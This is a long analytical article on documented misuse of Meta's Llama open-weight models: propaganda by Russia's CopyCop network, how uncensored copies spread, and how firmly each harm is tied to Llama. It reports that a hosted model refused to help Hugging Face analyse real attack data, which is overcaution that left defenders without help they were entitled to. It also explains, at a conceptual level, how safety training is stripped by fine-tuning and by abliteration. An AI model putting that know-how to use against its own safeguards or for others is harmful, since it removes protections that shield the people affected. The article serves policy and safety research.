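# Documented misuse of Meta's Llama models and what it shows about open release

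## What Meta released and what counts as harm traced to it

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Meta released it in stages between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta let people download Llama and run it themselves, while OpenAI and Google kept their main models on their own servers. Researchers, companies and hobbyists have built on Llama, and other people have used it for propaganda, fraud and sexual text involving children. Meta does not see these uses because the model runs on the user's own machine. Since the first copies leaked in March 2023, people have disagreed about whether Meta was wise to release it.

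### Open weights on a home computer

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The rest of the software only does arithmetic with them. If a developer publishes the file, the model has open weights, and anyone can download it for free, run it on their own equipment and modify it. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's earlier practice in these terms. Meta calls this "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of that term, disagrees because Llama's licence rules out some uses.

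The alternative is a hosted model, where the provider keeps the weights and users send requests over the internet through a website or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model). The provider can log the requests, close an account, or quickly change the model.

The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters. Each parameter normally takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone need about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than many home graphics cards have. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 4 gigabytes, but its answers get somewhat worse. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the 8-billion-parameter model or variants of it to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware. This was harder in March 2023, when a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*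 needed about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory to load a 7-billion-parameter model. Once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection. Meta receives no log of the user's conversations and cannot take the file back.

If the hobbyist asks for a phishing email, the model will probably refuse. The developer trains such refusals into the weights. For the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's annotators wrote prompts, compared pairs of answers and labelled them for safety. Meta then trained one model to score answers for helpfulness and another to score them for safety, and used both to fine-tune the chatbot.

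The first LLaMA had no such training. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, showed the difference in a letter of 6 June 2023 to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. When a user asked for a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who was in trouble and needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw research model, but the raw model was the one in circulation.

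The hobbyist can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions or the hobbyist's own emails. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA at modest cost to make Alpaca, a chatbot that followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing requests.

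### The releases

| Date | Release | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Approved researchers only; leaked 3 March 2023 |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | 7, 13, 70 | Download, with many commercial uses allowed |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8, 70 | As for Llama 2 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | As for Llama 2 |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | 109, 400 | As for Llama 2 |

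Meta also published a programming version, Code Llama, in August 2023, and two smaller updates, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, in late 2024. The smallest version of Llama 3.2 has 1 billion parameters. Meta announced Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with about 2 trillion parameters, but did not release it.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said the company would release the model under a noncommercial licence to researchers approved case by case, partly to prevent misuse. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the model, a file that users copy from one another without any central server. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where people share models, to remove some copies, and later that month it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the model. Both complied, but this did not affect the torrents. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful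 Meta large language model widely available online*, a Meta spokesperson said the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. By July Meta had dropped these restrictions altogether.

As of December 2026 Meta is again publishing weights, but under the name Muse. It had moved away from open release in April, when it kept its new model Muse Spark in-house, though it said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it hoped to open later versions. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October under Meta's own licence. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on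 two linked Apple desktop computers.

### The acceptable use policy

Anyone who uses a Llama model from Llama 2 onward accepts a list of prohibited uses. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, for:

- spam, fraud, disinformation, fake reviews and other false engagement
- impersonating a person without permission, or passing off the model's output as human writing
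- the sexual exploitation of children, including making or sharing such material and failing to report it
- malware and other malicious code
- harassment, violence and terrorism
- military purposes, espionage, and weapons

The list is broad enough that almost every harmful use in the public record violates it, often in several places. For example, a fake social media account that posts Llama's text as a person's opinion violates at least two clauses.

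The policy is hard to enforce because Meta cannot see what happens on other people's machines, whereas the provider of a hosted model could look through its own logs. Meta offers an email address for reporting breaches of the policy, a feedback form for risky output, a page for security bugs and a public issue tracker. All of these depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. If the hobbyist with the 8-billion-parameter model uses it to write fraudulent emails, the recipients will rarely know that a language model wrote them, let alone which one.

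The policy still gives Meta grounds for legal action against a company that openly breaks the terms, and firms that care about their contracts will presumably respect it. It is unlikely to deter people committing crimes, who have already accepted worse risks than breach of licence.

### What people predicted in 2023

Warnings began within days of the leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher quoted by gHacks, told people to expect a flood of personalised spam and phishing. CyberScoop judged that people could readily use the model for spam and disinformation, but that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes would take a fair amount of technical skill. In the same article, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued that Meta had ended up with the worst of both arrangements, because the model was still closed to most of the public but open to any malicious person who looked for it.

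By June, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2023) was arguing that the leak had let far-right users of 4chan develop chatbots that could help radicalise people. This is a claim about what the chatbots could do, and confirming the harm would require finding someone they had radicalised.

The US Senate letter contains the fullest set of predictions. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, expected misuse in spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They also warned that open models would always be available for crimes, including those involving obscene material about children. They had few existing cases to cite. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its public Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. The senators criticised Meta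 for apparently releasing the model without any meaningful risk assessment, and asked what it had done to track fraud and spam campaigns aimed at users of its own platforms. That question was shrewd because Meta can see a model's output on Facebook and Instagram even when it cannot see the model running.

The letter is more balanced than its reputation as an attack on open release suggests. The senators accepted that open models help outside researchers find and fix flaws, and that closed models could entrench a few large firms. They also conceded that people had misused ChatGPT, which is closed, for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. They argued for central control because a provider can update a hosted model and respond to abuse, but they limited that claim to the technology as it stood in 2023.

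Nearly all of these predictions concern ordinary crime, done faster or in greater volume, and later readers can check them by looking for cases. Nothing in the letter is about biological weapons or mass casualties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to that worry in a newsletter that CyberScoop quoted. He wrote that nobody knew the full range of what these models could do, so each one in wide circulation was another chance for somebody to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature". His warning is much harder to check, because a few years without such a discovery could be due to luck rather than safety.

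### How firmly a harm is tied to Llama

Return to the hobbyist, now sending fraudulent emails. An outsider could connect them to Llama through four kinds of evidence, listed here from the firmest to the weakest:

1. Operator's own statement. The person who ran the model names it, perhaps in a research paper, an advertisement or a court. This usually settles the matter, although people who sell criminal tools have reasons to lie about what is inside them.
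2. Technical trace. An investigator finds the model's name or files on a seized computer, in a log, or on an exposed server, meaning a machine whose model strangers can reach over the internet without a password. Such a trace identifies the model well. It may reveal much less about what anyone did with it.
3. Inference from traces in text. The emails contain leftovers such as a pasted instruction or a stray refusal, and an analyst concludes that a language model wrote them. Leftovers of this kind are often good evidence of machine writing and poor evidence of which machine.
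4. Family-level data only. Somebody counts downloads of Llama models, or computers running them. The count shows that people had the means, without connecting Llama to any particular harm.

Even the best of this evidence doesn't show how much the model contributed. Llama's marginal risk is the harm that its open weights add beyond what the same people could do with other available tools. That risk is small if the hobbyist could have written the same emails by hand, with ChatGPT, or with another company's open model. Clear evidence that Llama was used therefore doesn't make a case serious, and the attribution in alarming cases can be very weak.

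Confusion over names also causes errors. A Llama derivative is a model made by altering or merging Llama weights, and it counts as Llama whatever its maker calls it. Alpaca, for example, is a derivative without "llama" in its name. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and count other models as Llama, because some programs that run them have "llama" in their names. The program llama.cpp, which the developer Georgi Gerganov released a week after the leak, runs models on ordinary computers, and Ollama, which followed in July 2023, makes them simple to download and manage. Both handle models from many developers. Meta itself lists llama.cpp among the programs that run Muse Spark Open, which is not a Llama model. Finding Ollama on a criminal's computer is therefore evidence only of a local language model, unless the investigator also records which model was loaded.

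Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, is a separate case. In 2024 developers could download Llama 3.1, while ordinary users could try it through Meta AI in WhatsApp or on the web, according to Engadget's *Llama 3.1 is Meta's latest salvo in the battle for AI dominance*. The weights were the same, but Meta ran the assistant on its own servers, set its rules and could correct it within hours. If Meta AI gives a child an unsuitable answer, that is a failure of a hosted product, not misuse of open weights. Meta moved the assistant from Llama to Muse Spark in April 2026.

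### Two readings of the record

Nobody has tied a Llama model to catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate use that causes mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. People who favour open release take this as evidence for their position. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued in 2023 that earlier open models had so far brought more benefit than harm. Supporters add that people need more than text to carry out serious misuse, and that openness helps prevent a few organisations from controlling the technology. In an essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, covered in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), Zuckerberg warned against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies, institutions or governments.

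The other reading is that the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, whoever had them. Llama's standing among its rivals does not show which reading is right. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page ranks the largest model 2nd of the 67 that the research group tracked when the model came out in July 2024, and 169th of 248 by mid-2026. Meta therefore published something close to the best available at the time, but far below what models can do now. Llama's record is a reason for some confidence about Muse Spark Open if open release was safe because misuse is hard for reasons that have little to do with the model, but it offers very little if release was safe only because Llama could not do much.

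## How safeguards are removed and uncensored copies spread

Meta trains its chat models to refuse some requests, but the refusals are stored in the weights it releases, so anyone who has the weights can alter them until the model stops refusing. The result is called an uncensored model, a term that also covers models whose developers never trained them to refuse anything.

Most people who run an uncensored model got it from someone else. Suppose a developer removes the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and uploads the result to Hugging Face. A second person blends it with a model that writes better fiction. A third quantizes the blend so that it fits on a laptop, and uploads that version under a new name. Someone else adds it to a registry, a catalogue from which programs such as Ollama fetch models by name, and another person builds a chat application that uses it. These people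 may never speak to each other, and none of them contacts Meta.

### Removing refusals

In the older method, developers fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant never declines, so the model learns not to refuse. Some add harmful answers to make it better at producing them. Meta also published most Llama models in a base version that had not been trained to refuse, so developers who start from that version have no refusal training to remove.

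Removing a model's safeguards can take little money or time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites one team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Another team needed about 100 training examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 answer nearly everything it had refused.

The newer method, abliteration, needs no further training. A language model turns the text of a request into lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. In 2024 Andy Arditi and other researchers found that a single pattern in these numbers largely determines whether a chat model refuses. When they suppressed the pattern, the model mostly answered. Hobbyists then began editing models' weights so that the models could no longer produce the pattern.

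Both methods work, though not perfectly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a small sample of altered models with the originals. Further training raised the share of harmful prompts the models answered from 21% to 78%, and abliteration raised it from 13% to 68%.

Abliteration removes Llama's refusals but does not give it dangerous knowledge it lacked. An uncensored Llama is roughly as capable as the original, though training on harmful text can add a little knowledge. Sokhansanj argues that altered models lose almost nothing on ordinary tasks, but his tests show only that they rarely produce errors or nonsense. About 3% of their answers were of this kind, compared with none from the unaltered models.

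Downloading an uncensored model never took much skill, but making one did, as CyberScoop had predicted, until the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's free tool Heretic automated abliteration in November 2025. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the process can now take a few minutes, and by May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

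### How the copies multiply

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026, is the most complete survey of what happens after safeguards are removed. The firm searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model is uncensored, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known producers of such models had uploaded. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. Nearly a third were false hits. The rest, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies of such models and 547 merges.

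A merge combines the weights of two or more models that share a layout, roughly by averaging them. People do this to combine one model's tendency to answer with another's skill at reasoning or storytelling. In one case that Lin and colleagues tested, the source models answered 85% and 47% of harmful prompts, and the merged model answered 58%. The result isn't always a compromise, though, and the most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests was a merge that refused less than one of its source models. Merging also makes a model's origins less clear, because the result may be part Llama and part something else.

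The repackaged copies are mostly quantized versions, in file formats suited to home computers. On average there are about 2.4 of them for every original, but one producer's 192 models led to roughly 1,800 copies by other people. Mostly different people produce and repackage the models. At least 1,055 accounts had produced an uncensored model, most of them only once, and fewer than a quarter of those accounts also repackaged models.

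Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest, which made 2,905, takes requests from the public and has partly automated the process. Not all of this copying is meant to undermine safeguards, since the third-largest account converts models of every kind and only 6% of its output is uncensored.

It is harder to tell how much these copies matter to users. Sokhansanj found that quantized versions made up nearly half of the uploads in his survey but only a tenth of the downloads. The one-tenth figure is probably wrong, because he identified quantized versions by their labels rather than by checking the files, and the figure is hard to reconcile with his finding that the same leading account, which specializes in repackaging, drew 21.5% of all downloads.

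Developers' choice of tools seems to depend on convenience. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of that growth came before Heretic was released, while Ollama's registry was maturing.

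Dolphin is the most used family, with 499 of the 1,643 applications running on it. The developer Eric Hartford makes these uncensored models by fine-tuning other companies' weights. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to its place in Ollama's registry, where developers can easily download it. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, paid Hartford for a special version, and hobbyists then made 73 copies of it.

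Harm involving Dolphin models is hard to trace to Llama because some versions derive from Llama and others from models by the French company Mistral. Only the full version name shows which. The Venice.ai version derives from Mistral, as does the one behind two hacking tools that 10a Labs describes in detail. Users may not even see the version name. Lin and colleagues found that one paid role-play service had relabelled two Dolphin models, one derived from Mistral and one from Llama 3, as "LLMv1" and "LLMv2".

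10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as malicious by design, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous. The 25% figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the applications in a single pass, no person checked a sample, and the firm did not measure how often the model was wrong. Lin and colleagues, who had two security professionals review a smaller set of 229 such applications by hand, judged 14 of them malicious, or 6%, and thought most of the rest benign. The two groups used different criteria, so neither figure refutes the other. A program on GitHub may also have no users. The 1,643 applications have about seven "stars" each, the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

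### Llama's share of the supply

According to 10a Labs, 57% of the uncensored models derive from Western models, and Llama accounts for 52% of those. Multiplying the two, Llama's share of the total is about 30%. It may be slightly higher, because this breakdown leaves out merges, which most often involve Llama and Mistral.

That share is an average over two years, during which Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored uploads in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. They have since made up between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the rise.

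Lin and colleagues used a different method and arrived at a larger figure for Llama. They wanted to find uncensored models that were not advertised as such, but there were too many models to test. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them one after another, at ten minutes each, would take 13 years. So they used a model's origins to infer whether it was uncensored. For example, if a model's page gives no hint about its safeguards but lists a training set full of harmful answers, the model is probably uncensored.

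They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored", and built a graph linking each model to its parents and its training data. They then labelled 1,218 models known to be uncensored and 1,218 that had been through safety training, and used these to train a neural network. It classified each model using the model's own description and those of its neighbours in the graph, giving more weight to the more informative neighbours. It labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

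On the models with known labels, the method was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a plain keyword search. The researchers also tested 84 of the uncensored models directly and confirmed every one. The method wrongly marked the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's own Llama 3.2 as uncensored because Meta's page warns about risky output. About three quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of other uncensored models, so the number of distinct models is much smaller.

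Of these models, 5,294 come with a configuration file that records their internal layout, or architecture, and 2,820 of those (53%) use Llama's. This overstates Meta's share, because the file doesn't record who trained the model, and other companies have used Llama's architecture for their own models, including 01.AI in China (Yi) and Upstage in South Korea (SOLAR). Lin and colleagues counted Mistral (1,158) and Qwen2 (553) separately, so the Llama figure doesn't include the biggest rivals. Even if a quarter of the 2,820 came from other developers, Meta's share would still be 40%. The larger uncertainty is that more than half of the 11,598 models have no configuration file, and nobody knows whether Llama is as common among them.

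Sokhansanj's survey gives a similar but less reliable figure. He found 8,608 uploads by keyword and classified 4,386 of them, or 51%, as Llama based on names, tags and configuration data. That method may well have miscounted other models packaged for llama.cpp as Llama. He counted only 270 Mistral models, far fewer than Lin and colleagues found in a smaller set.

| Survey | Uploads covered | Llama's share | How the survey identified Llama |
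|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | about 30% | Base model, from the upload's metadata |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | 53% of those with a configuration file | Architecture |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | 51% | Names, tags and configuration data |

A model family's share of uploads does not measure how much people use it. No Llama model is among the ten most downloaded in Lin and colleagues' census. Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model leads with 20 million downloads, and the ten together have about 85 million, nearly half of the total for all 11,598 models. But this list is weak evidence of demand for models with their safeguards removed. Five of the ten are raw base models, which count as uncensored only because nobody trained them to refuse, and researchers and companies download such models for many reasons. Downloads are also a poor measure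 of the number of users, since a single user who keeps starting fresh cloud machines can account for hundreds.

For scale, all the uploads in Sokhansanj's survey had 43 million tracked downloads between them. One ordinary Qwen model had 38 million.

### If Meta had stayed out

From about mid-2025 onward, Meta's absence would probably have made little difference. 10a Labs concluded that people pick Qwen because it is widely available, not because they prefer Chinese models, which suggests they would have used whatever model was available. Later evidence also supports this. The output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month before Heretic to about 338 a month after it, even though Meta had released no new Llama small enough for an ordinary home computer since late 2024. This isn't a clean test, because people could still modify the old Llama weights. But by November 2026, all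 the examples of models offered for cyberattacks in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, came from the Chinese GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families rather than Llama.

Before March 2025, however, Llama's share in Sokhansanj's survey was about two thirds, and it was clearly the main starting point for uncensored models even allowing for his generous counting. Without it, hobbyists in the spring of 2023 would have had GPT-J and GPT-Neo, older and weaker models from the research group EleutherAI. Mistral's first model arrived that September, seven months after LLaMA. Lin and colleagues suggest that the success of Llama 2 may have encouraged Mistral and Alibaba to publish their own models. If so, hobbyists without Llama would have waited even longer for a stronger model.

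Meta's more lasting contribution may have been the tools that other people built around its model. More than half of the uploads in Sokhansanj's survey use a file format designed for llama.cpp, which began as a way to run the leaked LLaMA. Someone would surely have written a similar tool for another model, but perhaps not as early as March 2023. A fair guess is that Meta made usable uncensored models available several months to two years earlier than they would otherwise have been, and that this lead had mostly gone by 2025.

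### What an uncensored model will answer

Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts, covering 11 kinds of harm, to 84 uncensored models and 22 models with safeguards. The uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts, and the models with safeguards answered 23%. The uncensored models answered prompts about malware most often (89%, compared with 30% for the models with safeguards) and prompts about adult content least often (40%, compared with 15%). Two other language models graded the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was above 4 for the uncensored models and below 2 for the models with safeguards.

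The researchers' measure of refusal was crude. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, even if the model had changed the subject. Sokhansanj got much the same result with a better method. He gave 50 prompts to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. The altered models complied 80.0% of the time and the unaltered ones 19.2%. He also labelled 300 of the replies himself, and GPT-5 agreed with him on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them.

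Llama derivatives were among the least compliant of his altered models. He suggests that Meta's safety training was unusually strong and that traces of it remained, but only three of the 20 models have Llama in their names, too few to tell whether he is right.

Both studies also show that safeguards sometimes fail. An ordinary open model with its safeguards intact answers about one harmful prompt in five, so harmful requests already succeed occasionally, and removing the refusals makes them usually succeed. The term "unsafe" is also broad here. Some of Sokhansanj's prompts test compliance with Chinese law, and one is a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

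### Why an uncensored model is not itself a harm

A model without refusals causes harm only through what people do with it, and many of its uses are legal. Lin and colleagues list ten "malicious functionalities" that developers claim for their uncensored models. The most common is general uncensored content, followed by sexual role-play, which between adults is ordinary fiction in most countries. The list also includes medical advice and anatomy. The second most "liked" model in their census is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American company Perplexity altered to discuss subjects censored in China.

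Security work is the best-documented legitimate need for uncensored models. Defenders have to read malware and study attacks, and a cautious model can mistake them for attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, explains that the company first tried without success to analyse the intrusion by sending large amounts of real attack data to leading hosted models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that a hosted model had refused and that the company turned to an open one from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, but the Z.ai model was a standard release with its safeguards in place, so the case supports open weights more directly than it supports uncensored models.

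Others told the American broadcaster NPR that uncensored models can help catch criminals, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Weidmann, who made Heretic, defends it because he thinks a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask.

The evidence of harm in the same report is thin. In a pro-ISIS chat room, somebody claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out how much explosive would destroy a building, but the claim is unconfirmed and names no model. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted to make scam calls, though the advice may not have led to any. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information these models provide than about their tone. He has seen abliterated models cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone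 with nobody else to talk to.

The surveys are family-level data under the grades set out earlier. They show that there are many uncensored models and that a large share of them are Llama models, but they don't link any harm to Llama.

### Why takedowns fail

Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. They do not clearly ban a model that has only had its refusals removed, and the company mostly acts when users complain. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same maker's other abliterated GLM-5.3 and similar models from other people, and did not answer questions about why it treated them differently. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about such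 models.

Clearer rules would not solve the problem of copies. Once others have repackaged a model, removing the original takes down only its author's page. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest copying account, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 repackaged models. The firm says copies of these models remain elsewhere but doesn't give a count. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models they studied, or 33%, on at least one of five other hosting sites, with nearly all of them on OpenCSG and ModelScope. A takedown on Hugging Face does not remove copies from those two sites or from the computers of people who have downloaded them.

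People also prepare for takedowns. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short grace period. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord, downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. These were image models, but language model files are just as easy to copy. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep Heretic available in case the large sites restrict abliterated models.

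Takedowns could still help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everybody is different. If three accounts make half of the copies, and nearly half of the applications rely on Ollama, then a few decisions at Hugging Face and Ollama could make uncensored models noticeably harder for casual users to find. Banning the big copying accounts would also hurt people who only want an ordinary model that fits on their computer. And because the copying is largely automated, a newcomer could replace a banned account quite quickly.

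## Use by states for propaganda, surveillance and military research

Some state-linked groups have used Llama, even though a government has less need for a free model than a hobbyist does. A government can pay for ChatGPT and disguise where its staff log in from, or train its own model. A Russian propaganda network has probably used Llama to fill fake news sites, researchers tied to the Chinese military have built a question-answering model on it, and someone probably in China worked on code for a surveillance tool that would run on it.

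### CopyCop's fake newspapers

The Russian network that the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop is also known as Storm-1516. The fullest account of it is Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, published in September 2025. The company's analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the network's websites. They say he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, an organisation in Moscow, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They also cite the Washington Post and the US Treasury as saying the GRU helped pay for the servers he runs language models on.

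By September the network had set up more than 300 sites that year. Most were aimed at France (141), Germany (94) and the United States (35), with names like Silver City News and Courrier France 24. The operators register the addresses in batches. A language model then rewrites articles from real news outlets, so each site has a plausible supply of national news, entertainment and technology stories. A site may do nothing else for months. When the operators have a false story to spread, they post it on one of the sites, and pro-Russian influencers share it as though a real newspaper had broken it. The 35 American sites were all registered on the same day in January 2025. Recorded Future found only six that had carried such a story or appeared on social media.

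People produce most of the false stories. Recorded Future thinks the Moscow centre prepares most of them and Dougan prepares some, using deepfake videos, forged documents and interviews with invented whistleblowers. In July 2025, for example, a site imitating the broadcaster France Télévisions claimed that the French government had sold its stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister. Llama, if it is the model used, mainly produces the ordinary news around such stories.

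The division of labour isn't strict. In June 2025 Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about leaked NATO intelligence on a huge upcoming Russian attack. The article ended with a language model's note that the rewrite aimed to "provide a clear and concise summary of the original text". Two other Russian networks then spread the story.

### Which model wrote the articles

The best evidence that Llama was used comes from Dougan himself. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news and said that somebody needed to train one from the Russian perspective. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models "originally trained in the West", and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama. Dougan is a propagandist, but he had little to gain by naming Meta's model. It is less clear whether he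 meant the model that already wrote his articles or one he hoped to improve.

In June 2025 Dougan told a French television interviewer that he ran his own models. The footage included a script with a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama runs models locally but is not specific to Llama, so the script supports his claim without showing which model he used. In March 2025 Recorded Future had found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface for self-hosted models, on a web address tied to him. The page also supports his claim without identifying the model.

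The remaining evidence is in the articles. On 19 February 2025, one of the American sites published a model's reply to its instructions along with the news. According to the reply, the model could not visit websites and would rely on information up to January 2023. That date is a knowledge cutoff, the point where a model's training data ends. Cutoffs vary between models, so Recorded Future used the date to narrow down the candidates.

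The closest match it found has a cutoff of March 2023, two months too late. The mismatch is a minor problem, because the cutoff a model reports is often wrong, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and a derivative can pick up a false date from the conversations used to fine-tune it. But this unreliability also makes the date weak evidence for any particular model.

Recorded Future also seems to have confused two versions of Llama. It attributes the March 2023 cutoff to Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta's documentation gives that date for Llama 3 8B and December 2023 for Llama 3.1. It also describes the two uncensored models it proposes, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, as versions of 3.1, although both are named after Llama 3. Elsewhere it refers only to Llama 3. If the cutoff is reliable evidence, it points to Llama 3.

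Recorded Future's choice of those two derivatives is little more than a guess, based on their being the most popular uncensored versions on Hugging Face and in Ollama's registry. Their popularity is a good reason to check them first, especially as Dolphin models are so widely used, but it isn't evidence that Dougan in particular used them. Recorded Future calls both models likely in its key findings, but says in the detailed discussion only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them. Even the size is uncertain, because it was inferred from the same cutoff date. With the GRU helping to pay for his servers, Dougan could presumably have afforded a machine that runs the 70-billion-parameter version.

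The evidence is weaker for more precise claims. Dougan's statement ties CopyCop to the Llama family, and the script and login page are technical traces of some kind of local model. The only support for the specific version is an inference from leftover text. CopyCop likely used Llama in 2025 and plausibly used the small Llama 3, but nobody outside the network knows which derivative it was.

### The network before Llama 3

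CopyCop was already doing much the same thing before Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* reports that the company found the network in early March, when its operators were using a language model to copy, translate and slant articles from mainstream outlets for sites aimed at readers in the United States, Britain and France. The operators must have started with another model, which Recorded Future did not name in its summary.

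The next report, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, came out in June 2024. The network had registered 120 new sites in three days in May. It was rewriting articles within 24 hours of their first publication and publishing them under the names of more than 1,000 invented journalists. The company found little to no amplification of the new AI-written articles on social media. A month earlier, it had noticed that the material gaining attention was produced by people.

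The date of the switch is uncertain. Llama 3 had been out for only three weeks when the operators registered those 120 sites, so it is unclear whether they were using it by then. They had probably switched by autumn 2024, because the Washington Post's reporting on Dougan appeared that October and Recorded Future treats its own evidence of self-hosted Llama 3 as support for the newspaper's findings.

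If Llama had made a large difference, the network should have changed by 2025. It did expand to more countries and add sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which Recorded Future cites as an example of what language models can do for such networks. But it is doubtful that Llama contributed to the new sites, because none of these languages is among the eight that Meta lists as supported by Llama 3.1. The operators may have used Llama anyway and accepted poor text in these languages, or they may have used something else.

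In other respects Recorded Future found the methods "broadly unchanged", with marginal improvements. The pace of expansion doesn't suggest that the operators had been waiting for a better model either. They registered 120 sites in three days in 2024, and took more than eight months of 2025 to set up about 300. The comparison is rough because the network's targets also changed, and the operators may already have been using Llama 3 in May 2024. The articles Recorded Future found in early March 2024, before Llama 3 was released, are better evidence that the operators could manage without it.

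### What running its own model gained and cost

Dougan doesn't need an account that a company could close, and no company can read his instructions, warn the governments he is targeting or change the model so that it refuses his requests. Because the model is uncensored, it also doesn't refuse this kind of work, whereas hosted models sometimes do. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

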